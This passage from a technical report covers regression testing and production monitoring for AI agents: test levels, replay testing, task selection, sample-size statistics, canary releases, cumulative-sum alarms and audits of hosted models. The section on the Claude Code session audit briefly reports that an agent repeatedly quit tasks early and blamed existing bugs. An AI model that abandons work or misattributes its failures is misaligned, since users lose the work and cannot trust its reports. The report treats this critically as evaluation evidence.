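The companies' reforms mostly address the gap that each incident exposed. A test for sycophancy, for example, won't detect that a model has become too cautious or too terse. In September 2025, Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places. Seven months later, it released a prompt that had passed weeks of evaluations but later failed a broader set. The new checks were meant to find server faults, but this fault came from two lines of text in the prompt.

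## What should be tested before a changed component is released, and how many runs does it take?

A test suite can miss a regression because none of its tasks triggers the fault, or because it has too few runs to tell the fault from chance. Testing a changed component alone, with its neighbours, and inside the complete agent reduces the risk that no task triggers the fault. Telling the fault from chance takes many runs, and detecting a three-point drop in an agent's success rate may require about 1,000 tasks, each run on both the old and new versions.

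### Three levels of test

Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, run their three levels of test in order, from single components up to the complete agent. They stop as soon as a level fails, so the expensive tests run only on versions that have passed the cheap ones. For the office agent, the levels could look like this:

| Level | Example | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
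|---|---|---|---|
| Skill alone | The extraction skill gets a known report | Bad instructions, broken scripts, a misread layout | Wrong choice of skill, bad input from other components |
| Interface between components | The extraction skill gets whatever the search tool returns | Renamed fields, changed units, malformed replies | Faults that involve further components or a longer run |
| Whole agent | A user makes a request, and the test checks the spreadsheet | Wrong choice of skill, conflicting instructions, errors that build up over several steps | Faults too rare or too small for the number of runs |

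A team that reruns tests only when code changes will miss the other causes of altered behaviour that Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists, such as new model versions, edited prompts and new documents in the search index. How much to rerun depends on how far the change can reach:

| Change | Skill alone | Interfaces | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
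| A skill's instructions or scripts | That skill | Its neighbours | Tasks that use it |
| A skill's name or description | Not needed | Choice of skill across the library | All tasks, including unrelated ones |
| A tool or the search index | Not needed | Every skill that uses it | Tasks that use it |
| Model, system prompt, harness or serving software | Every skill | All | All tasks |
| New kinds of input | Affected skills, with new examples | Components that pass the input on | New tasks with that input |

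Editing one sentence of a skill's description can affect tasks that never use the skill. The row for descriptions is easy to get wrong because such an edit looks like a smaller change than rewriting a script.

Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) recommends a cheaper schedule. Tests with a mocked model, which returns scripted replies, run on every code change. Tests with the real model run every night because they are slower and cost money. This schedule protects users only if each release waits for the next nightly run.

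### Three conditions for a skill library

Tank and Nama recommend comparing results with no library, with descriptions only, and with the full skills. A team can use this comparison to separate the effect of the skills' instructions from that of their descriptions.

Suppose the office agent passes 70 of 100 tasks with no library, 66 with descriptions only and 74 with the full skills. The descriptions reduce successes by four and the instructions add eight, so the owners should try rewording the descriptions before changing the instructions. If the results were 70, 75 and 74, the instructions would add nothing, and a few lines in the system prompt might work as well as the skills. In either case, differences this small could be due to chance.

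When a team adds one skill to an existing library, it should test three conditions in order: the current library as the baseline, the same library with only the new skill's description added, and the library with the complete new skill. In the second condition, the model may try to open the new skill, find nothing there and waste several steps. If the traces show many such attempts, the results partly reflect the missing file.

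### Checking the steps as well as the result

A structural test checks how the agent reached its answer. It runs a task, searches the trace for particular steps and fails if they are missing or wrong.

Kohl and colleagues built such tests for an assistant that helps drivers. In one, a customer gives a name and a new phone number and asks the assistant to update the account. The test passes only if the trace contains a call that looks up the customer and another that updates the record with the right customer number and phone number. The wording of the reply doesn't affect the result, so testing the agent in another language only requires translating the request.

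Another test scripts the model's early replies, because the model might otherwise take the conversation somewhere else and never reach the booking. In the script, the assistant offers to diagnose the car and finds nothing wrong. The real model then takes over, and the customer asks for winter tyres next Monday. The trace must show that the agent listed the available appointments and booked the right one.

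A test may also need to check the order of an agent's steps. A second agent helps engineers find the causes of cloud service failures, many of which produce similar error messages. Its test requires it to look up the system's architecture before reading the error logs, because otherwise it tends to form wrong theories.

These tests make a fault easier to locate, but they can fail a version that solves the task by another valid route. They can also pass a version that takes all the right steps but copies the wrong number, so the office agent still needs a check on the spreadsheet itself. A test that scripts all of the model's replies doesn't check the model's own choices. Red Hat gives the example of an updated agent that searches the web whenever a user says "Hello", even though it passed every test with a mocked model.

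Kohl and colleagues report that structural tests made faults quicker to trace and tests easier to reuse, but they have no measurements to support this. Their tests of the driver's assistant ran 96% of its code. That figure covers only the harness and tools, because code coverage doesn't measure a model's decisions.

### Turning a recorded failure into a test

Past failures are the best source of new tests, but an agent may not repeat a failure when it is run again. The model can answer differently, and the documents or databases it used may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by recording the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next.

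Full replay returns every recorded output and reproduces the run exactly. Cut-point replay returns only some of the recorded outputs and runs the other steps live with new code. In one example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of a stock, and the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developers add a limit to the trading tool. To test it, Chronicle replays the model's recorded request to sell 1,000 shares and runs the new tool on it. The test passes if the tool blocks the sale.

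Replacing the tool with its recorded output would make this test useless. The replay would show the bad sale whether or not the new tool had a limit, because the new code would never run.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including a wrong currency, an oversized refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired tool and a harmless edit. A baseline that replayed every output failed all three versions every time.

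They then made 192 copies of the repaired tools, each with one small deliberate change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them and the baseline detected none. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have found them. The remaining 31 altered details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. No undetected change allowed the recorded unsafe action.

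This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it finds faults in real agents. All six agents had three steps and a simulated model, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Each recording also covers a single input, so a test built from the $190,000 sale can't show whether the new limit blocks a legitimate order.

Cut-point replay suits changes to tools and harnesses best. To test a new model, the engineer has to run it live, and it may then make a tool call that isn't in the recording. Chronicle stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than it did in the recording, but it doesn't detect changes in the order of steps. Any live tool that can delete files or spend money should run in a sandbox.

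### Choosing which tasks to rerun

Running the whole test suite after every change can be too expensive. CASPER, a method from Muse and colleagues, runs a few tasks from each part of the suite and estimates where regressions are most likely.

CASPER starts from the traces of the old version. For a programming agent, it calculates ten measures of behaviour, such as how much of the run the agent spent on testing and whether it kept editing the same file. A search algorithm then divides the suite into slices of 5 to 19 tasks on which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same result. After a change, the new version attempts one to four tasks from each slice. A classifier trained on earlier changes uses the results to predict which slices have regressed, and CASPER ranks those first.

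Muse and colleagues tested this on the 500 software faults of SWE-bench Verified with two changes of model and two changes of prompt.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Reworded submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
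| New format for tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the change that raised the success rate by almost 25 points lowered performance on a fifth of the slices. The researchers scored the ranking by the share of regressed slices a tester would have found by each point in the list, averaged over all points. CASPER beat a random order by 7.7% to 49.5%, and usually did better with more tasks per slice. With 52 slices, it needs between 52 and 208 runs of the new version instead of 500.

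The advantage may be smaller in practice, because these figures use the best of 12 settings for each change. Some of the regressed slices may also be noise, since a slice counts as regressed if even one more of its tasks fails. A slice whose tasks all passed before can only stay the same or get worse. CASPER is useful for deciding where to look first, but a low rank doesn't show that a slice is safe.

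### Letting a new skill into the library

Agents that write their own skills can produce several candidate skills an hour, too many for people to test by hand. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent an automatic admission gate, which tests each proposed edit on up to 36 earlier tasks. The agent failed half of these tasks on its first attempt and passed the other half.

The results from that first attempt may be out of date, so GRASP reruns the current library on the same tasks. Let F₀ be the number of previously failing tasks that now pass, and R₀ the number of previously passing tasks that now fail. F(c) and R(c) are the same counts with candidate edit c. GRASP admits the candidate only if

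(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

The first condition requires a net improvement. The second is a regression budget, set by how many previously passing tasks the current library fails on the rerun. If the current library has F₀ = 2 and R₀ = 3, a candidate with F = 7 and R = 3 has a net improvement of 5 and stays within the budget. A candidate with F = 12 and R = 5 has a net improvement of 8, but GRASP rejects it because it fails five previously passing tasks.

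On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated hospital record system, Moll and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Full method | 88.8% |
| Without the regression budget | 81.8% |
| Without the gate | 63.5% |
| Gate's tests run, but edits chosen at random | 67.2% |

Running the same tests but ignoring the results helped little, so the benefit comes from acting on them. The evidence is weaker for the budget than for the gate, because seven points is not much more than the variation between training runs.

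The gate can also pass a skill that breaks working tasks. If a skill breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, it has a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of breaking none of the 18 in the sample. The budget counts failures without checking which tasks failed, so a candidate can break one task and still be accepted if another happens to pass this time. A larger sample should reduce such errors, but doubling it to 72 tasks didn't improve the final success rate. The tests already account for about three-quarters of the model calls during training.

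### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same 400 tasks and finds 30 regressions and 18 gains. The new version completes 12 fewer tasks, which lowers the success rate by three percentage points. McNemar's test, which Tank and Nama use to compare skill libraries, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the change made the agent neither better nor worse overall.

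Let p_R be the probability that a task goes from pass to fail, and p_G the probability that it goes from fail to pass. The success rate changes by p_G − p_R, so if it hasn't changed, p_R = p_G. Tasks with the same result both times reveal nothing about which of the two is larger. Among the tasks whose result changed, the probability that a given one is a regression is

p_R / (p_R + p_G) = 1/2

If the tasks are independent, counting regressions among n changed results is therefore like counting heads in n tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly i regressions is C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Let m be the smaller of the two counts. Adding up all results at least as lopsided, in either direction, gives

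p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

(If the two counts are equal, p is 1.) Here n = 48 and m = 18, so p is about 0.11. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the team has not shown that the new version is worse.

The test hasn't shown that the new version is safe. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.4. A team that can't accept a loss of more than five points should not release this version just because the p-value is above 0.05. It should decide on the largest acceptable loss before testing, then keep testing until the interval excludes any larger loss.

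To plan a test, the team needs the share of tasks whose result changes, ψ, and the size of the drop it wants to detect, d. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the 5% level, the number of tasks is approximately

N = (1.96·√ψ + 0.84·√(ψ − d²))² / d²

With ψ = 48/400 = 0.12 and d = 0.03, this gives about 1,040 tasks, or 2,080 runs over both versions. With the original 400 tasks, the team had less than a 50% chance of detecting the drop. At the same rate of changed results, detecting a five-point drop would take about 370 tasks, and detecting a one-point drop about 9,400.

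Using different tasks for each version is far less efficient. If the true success rates are p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, with an average of p̄ = 0.685, the number needed for each version is

N = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / d²

or about 3,760, which makes 7,520 runs in total. The paired test needs fewer runs because it compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

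Small suites can detect only large or very one-sided changes. Five regressions and no gains give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03, so a team needs at least six changed results to reach the 5% level. In the example at the start of this report, the revised extraction skill caused eight regressions and ten gains, which gives p = 0.81. If all eight regressions involve foreign currencies and none of the gains do, the same test on the foreign-currency tasks alone gives p = 0.008. The team would have to choose that group before seeing the results, because almost any set of regressions has something in common.

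### How many runs per task?

A single run can't show whether an agent always solves a task or only usually does. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 simple questions about text and pictures, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the ordinary score is c/6. Pass^4 is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct, which is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). A model that gets five of the six right has an ordinary score of 83% but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. Its pass@4, which is easily confused with pass^4 but is the chance that at least one of the four is correct, would be 100%.

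The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below it on the stricter measure.

Any measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row will give lower scores, so the gap is partly arithmetic. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it answered inconsistently. Repeating a question exposes only the inconsistent ones. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one variant that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A suite with one wording of each request could therefore miss a steady failure,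 however often the team runs it.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and they tested single answers without tools, so their percentages don't predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary work. But an agent that works unattended needs to succeed every time. If its success rate on a daily task falls from 95% to 90%, its chance of succeeding four days in a row falls from 81% to 66%.

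Red Hat suggests running each test request eight times and requiring a success rate such as 85%, which in practice means at least seven successes. It calls this "pass@k", though that term normally means at least one success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would fail this test 19% of the time, and one that succeeds 75% of the time would pass it 37% of the time. Eight runs can expose a badly broken task, but even eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. To confirm that success on one task has fallen from 90% to 70%, a team would need about 60 runs of each version.

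For the agent as a whole, new tasks are usually worth more than repeats. With N tasks and k runs of each task per version, the variance of the measured change is about

(τ² + 2v/k) / N

Here τ² measures how much the true change differs from task to task, and v is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a fifth of the tasks have a 50% chance of passing on each run and the rest always give the same result, so v = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and let τ² be 0.02. With one run per version, the numerator is 0.12, which matches the earlier example. With five, it falls to 0.04, so the team needs about 350 tasks instead of 1,040. But the total number of runs rises from about 2,080 to 3,500, so repeats make sense when good tasks are scarcer than computing time.

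A team that runs a task several times should average its results before comparing the versions. Treating ten runs of one task as ten separate tasks would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Many comparisons and unreliable environments

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a change has no effect at all, 18 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one apparent effect 60% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/18 = 0.0028. In the skill-library study by Tank and Nama, five of 18 results were significant before this correction and three afterwards.

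The correction also makes real regressions easier to miss because it sets a stricter threshold. A reasonable compromise is to choose one main test in advance, such as the change in overall success, and treat results for individual groups of tasks as tentative. The team can then retest any suspicious group with new tasks of the same kind.

The test environment also adds errors. A website may be slow during one version's runs, or a database may still contain changes from an earlier task. Engineers can reduce these errors by resetting the environment before each run and alternating versions, so that a temporary fault affects both. GRASP also leaves out tasks that hit an error during the rerun of the current library.

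Running the old version twice and comparing the results shows how much noise remains. If 10% of results differ between those runs, a 12% difference after a change is mostly noise. With less noise, the team needs fewer tasks. If the share of changed results fell from 12% to 6%, the team could detect the same three-point drop with about 520 tasks instead of 1,040.

Running a test more times doesn't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Tank and Nama rechecked 663 failed spreadsheets with software that could calculate more of the formulas and found that 226 were correct. The correction added 42 to 49 successes per library for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 to 18 for the other two models, so the faulty grader had also distorted the comparison between models.

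### What no fixed suite can catch

A test suite can reveal faults only in the situations it covers. If a new version passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from users' requests, its owners can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such requests. That estimate doesn't cover next month's requests or conditions the tests leave out, such as a long break in the middle of a session. The Claude Code prompt that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 had passed weeks of tests before a broader set revealed a drop in performance.

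The tests also go out of date. Red Hat advises teams to review the expected results whenever they add a tool, edit a prompt or switch models, and to make the agent's author responsible for the review. If an agent changes every week, Red Hat recommends holding off on tests until the design settles, because they would go out of date before they could help.

Using the same suite to choose between versions inflates the chosen version's score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on 400 tasks and releases the one with the best score. With the run-to-run variance in the earlier example, luck alone will make the winner look about two points better than it is, so a real loss of two points could go unnoticed. The usual protection is a second set of tasks used only for the final check.

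Passing tests on familiar tasks may also reveal little about performance on unfamiliar ones. Moll and colleagues added GRASP's gate to five other methods that help agents learn from their mistakes. Success on familiar types of task rose by 1.6 to 15 points, but success on new types fell by an average of 0.1 points. GRASP itself did improve success on new types, which the researchers attribute to its small library and its ability to edit or remove skills as well as add them.

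Finally, a suite can become too easy. An agent that easily passes every task can lose a good deal of ability before any task fails. The suite is still worth keeping to catch serious breakage, but to notice a smaller decline, the team needs to add harder tasks or require success on every repeat and every variant.

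## How can a regression be detected in an agent that is already running?

Tests before release cover only the tasks and conditions that someone chose, so an agent's owners also need to monitor it in use. Live requests don't come with correct answers to check against, and the owners often learn late, or never, whether a request succeeded. The signals they get immediately, such as the number of tool calls, do not measure success.

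### What the owners can watch

| Signal | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checked outcomes for each skill | Success on real requests | Checks come late or cover few runs |
| Scheduled probe tasks | Success on the same fixed tasks every day | They leave out new inputs and unusual conditions |
| User corrections and interruptions | Mistakes that someone noticed | They also depend on the user's patience and workload |
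| Tool-call patterns | How the agent works | A new pattern may be just as good |
| Retries, tokens and running time | How much work a request takes | Harder requests and slow servers raise them too |
| Complaints | Problems bad enough to report | Complaints can feed on each other, and many users never write |

Only checked outcomes and probe tasks measure success directly. The other signals are also worth recording because they are available immediately and can point to a particular fault. If the office agent used to open its extraction skill on 95% of requests for a figure and now opens it on 60%, the model is probably skipping the skill, even if nobody has found a wrong number yet.

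User complaints are the hardest sign of a regression to interpret, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. In April 2026, Claude users traded anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts across several forums to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

### Late answers and drifting graders

Suppose the finance department finds the office agent's wrong figures only when it closes the books, and 40% of errors surface within a week. If the true failure rate is a steady 10%, last week's runs will appear to have failed only 4% of the time, so the agent will always seem to have just improved. The owners can correct for this by comparing weeks using only the errors found within a fixed period after each run, such as seven days. They can also check a random sample of runs by hand every day, which covers fewer runs but gives faster and less biased results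 than waiting for complaints.

Many companies use a language model to grade the runs instead. Let a be the share of failures that the grader passes, and b the share of successes that it rejects. If the true success rate is s, the recorded rate is

recorded success = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If 30% of failures are scored as successes (a = 30%) and 5% of successes are scored as failures (b = 5%), a skill that succeeds 90% of the time scores 88.5%. If its success rate falls to 80%, its score falls to 82%, so a 10-point loss appears as a 6.5-point loss.

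The grader can also change, for instance when its vendor updates the model. If it starts to reject 15% of successes, a healthy skill's score drops to 79.5% and the owners look for a fault that doesn't exist. If it instead starts to pass 60% of failures, a skill whose true success rate has fallen to 80% scores 88%, which almost completely hides the loss.

To detect changes in the grader, the owners can have it re-mark a few hundred old, human-graded runs every week. The runs stay the same, so any lasting shift in the marks comes from the grader. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to judge fixes from the SWE-bench benchmark. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the benchmark's own reference fixes, all of which pass its automated grader.

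### Canary releases

A canary release sends a small random share of users, say 5%, to the new version of an agent while everyone else stays on the old one. This limits the damage from a bad change. It also gives the owners a fair comparison, because both versions run at the same time and a change in what users ask for affects both. Before the release starts, the owners decide what to measure and how large a loss they will accept.

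The owners keep this split in place for a set period, which engineers call soaking, because some faults take time to appear. A one-hour canary could not have exposed the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. If the new version stays within the agreed limit, the owners raise its share of users in steps, for example to 25%, 50% and then 100%. Otherwise, they return its users to the old version.

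Canary traffic may include too few uses of a rare skill to reveal a regression. Suppose the office agent handles 2,000 requests a day and 2% of them need the extraction skill. A 5% canary gets 100 requests a day, two of which use the skill, so the skill runs six times in three days. If its success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, there is a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that all six runs succeed. Detecting the drop with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 90 uses in the canary, or 45 days. The overall success rate doesn't help, because it falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

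The owners could instead split the extraction requests evenly between the two versions. Each version would get 20 requests a day and need about 200 for the comparison, so the test would take ten days, but it would expose half of those users to a possible fault. It is safer to run the new version on copies of real requests and compare its answers with the old version's without delivering the new ones, provided its tools can't change anything outside the test.

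### A running alarm for one skill

After the release is complete, the owners no longer have an old version to compare with, and a later change can still damage a skill. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up small pieces of evidence for a decline. After each run, the monitor updates a sum S:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x)

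For detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, x is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the latest result's probability at 80% to its probability at 90%. A success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 to S, and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693. The alarm goes off when S reaches 4, so six failures in a row are enough to trigger it.

While the skill is healthy, the average step is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.037, and S keeps returning to zero. After the fall, the average step is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 = +0.044. Dividing 4 by 0.044 gives 90 runs, but the sum can't sink below zero, which shortens the average wait to about 75. The limit of 4 is a choice:

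| Alarm limit | Average runs to detect a fall to 80% | Average runs between false alarms at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 50 | About 600 |
| 4 | About 75 | About 1,800 |
| 5 | About 95 | About 5,000 |

If the extraction skill runs 20 times a day and somebody checks every result, a limit of 4 detects the fall in about four days and raises a false alarm about once in three months. An owner who watches 20 such skills will get a false alarm every four or five days and may want the higher limit. If somebody checks only one run in ten, detection takes ten times as long. A smaller fall, to 85%, would take roughly 200 checked runs to set off this alarm.

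These figures apply when runs fail independently. Six bad scans from one supplier would trigger the alarm even if the skill had not degraded. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether each score is unusual given the previous ones, and notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn while in use.

Cumulative sums also work on signals that need no checking. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what healthy runs look like, then applies cumulative sums to how surprising each new step is. The monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step. It is meant to catch individual runs that are going wrong, but a doubling of its alarm rate from one month to the next would be a reason to suspect a regression.

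### Checking every day without fooling oneself

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance. If the team instead tests a harmless canary after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Newer methods stay valid however often the team checks the results.

A sequential test based on betting can detect a regression while the agent runs. It starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it each time the skill fails, multiplies it by 0.889 each time the skill succeeds, and signals a regression if the wealth reaches 20. If the skill still succeeds 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. If the skill succeeds only 80% of the time, the wealth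 reaches 20 after roughly 70 runs.

The natural logarithms of the multipliers, 0.693 for 2 and −0.118 for 0.889, are the cumulative-sum steps. Unlike the cumulative sum, the wealth has no floor. After 200 healthy runs it will typically have shrunk to less than a thousandth of its starting value, and a decline that begins then takes about 230 runs to detect. The bet therefore suits a canary, which has a clear starting point. The cumulative sum is better for watching a skill for months, although it will eventually raise a false alarm.

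*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on a document-search system that was supposed to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. When the allowed chance of a false alarm was 5%, the measured rate was at most 4%. In simulated streams built from a real model's scores, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in every harmful case and in none of the harmless ones. This is useful for a busy service, but even at 40 uses a day, the office agent would need more than four months to run its extraction skill 5,000 times.

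### Has the hosted model changed?

A company that rents its model can also test the model directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two collections of answers. One comes from the service today, the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which the text matches. It then computes

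distance = (average match within the old answers) + (average match within the new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

If two answers from the same collection match in 12 positions on average, but two from different collections match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, the program shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates the distance each time.

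With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then used it to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 of the services gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly checks of one model would cost $146 a year with this method and 14 cents with the paper's own. The paper's method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. On 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, it gave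 a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of further training.

The team also watched 189 live services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. When they asked providers about some of these, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real. The method also depends on providers returning probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach did so.

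Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that dependence in a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A tiny change to the model can then alter which token appears, so the output text is enough to detect it. They report detection as good as the best methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

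A very strict test flags all honest providers too, because they choose different settings. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses the harder case where a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. It first adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, and wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers set the threshold of another test, Model Equality Testing, to tolerate the same variation among honest providers, it detected none of the substitutions they tried it on.

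However, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method can't be used to audit Claude or GPT. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that works from text alone and estimates what share of requests goes to another model.

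A provider can also keep the same model but cut its reasoning. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) send a reseller each problem twice in random order, once at the paid effort level and once at a lower one. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The auditor bets that the paid answer is better on each pair, and certifies the service if the accumulated wealth passes a threshold. If the starting wealth is spread evenly over all possible stakes, six straight wins bring it to 18 and seven to 32, so passing a threshold of 20 takes at least seven pairs. The shortest certifications matched this minimum, at 14 requests, and the lowest cost was about $0.001.

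The method could certify 20 of the 27 models tested, and it wrongly certified 3.7% of deliberately downgraded services. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model. But the test only shows that the paid level gets better treatment than the lower one, so a provider that reduced reasoning at every level could still pass.

All these audits detect changes in the model service, but a change may be an improvement, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the regression suite. The audits also send requests directly to the service, so they would have missed all three Claude Code faults of 2026, which were outside the service.

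### Public benchmarks

A daily benchmark of the complete product can detect such faults. Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. With so few tasks, a change must reach about 13.8 points to be significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks. A real ten-point loss would exceed the daily threshold on fewer than a third of days.

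The tracker can find smaller losses over longer periods. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to a significant drop of about 4% over a month. But *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) notes that the tracker still read "Nominal" around the time Laurenzo's audit appeared in April 2026. The drop may have been too small to register, or the benchmark tasks may have been too unlike the long sessions users were complaining about.

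Cost also limits such projects. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### What 6,852 sessions could show

The audit in the GitHub complaint, which PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributes to Laurenzo, counted the agent's actions in the records that Claude Code saves of every session on the user's computer. It used no probe tasks or benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from the logs of one engineer, whom it calls Ben, so the sessions were apparently not Laurenzo's own. The full text is also available from benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

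| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is good evidence that the agent worked differently in March, and it gives dates that a vendor can compare with its own changes. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week. The drop came before any of the three faults Anthropic later confirmed, but just after Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. The lower default effort of March probably doesn't explain the change in these sessions, because Laurenzo said the team had been using maximum effort without any benefit.

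The audit can't show how much ability the agent lost, because it didn't measure whether tasks succeeded. An agent that reads fewer files may be careless, or it may already know where to look. The rise in interruptions suggests carelessness, but interruptions also depend on the user.

The engineer's work changed at the same time. In February the engineer ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of prompts the engineer typed hardly changed. The baseline also rests on little data. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with 15,000 in the third. The number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, when the agent was supposedly still working well.

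The most quoted figure, 173, is the weakest. It counts how many times after 8 March the engineer's script stopped the agent from quitting early or blaming existing bugs. The script never fired before that date, but the engineer had added each phrase it searched for after seeing the agent use it, so it was bound to find more of them in the bad period. The totals are also inconsistent, since the counts add up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

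benvanik proposes that Anthropic track such corrections across all its users as an early warning. With many users and a list of phrases fixed in advance, this could work, since one person's change of projects would hardly affect the total. For a single engineer, a more convincing test would be to give the agent some of January's tasks again, starting from the same files, and compare the results.

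## How is the responsible change found and reversed?

After an alarm goes off, the agent's owners know that something has got worse and roughly when. They still have to find the change that caused it, then undo that change or repair its effects. They can usually find the cause with a few comparisons if the old versions still run. Undoing the change is often harder, because components come to depend on one another and vendors withdraw old models.

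### A dated record of every version

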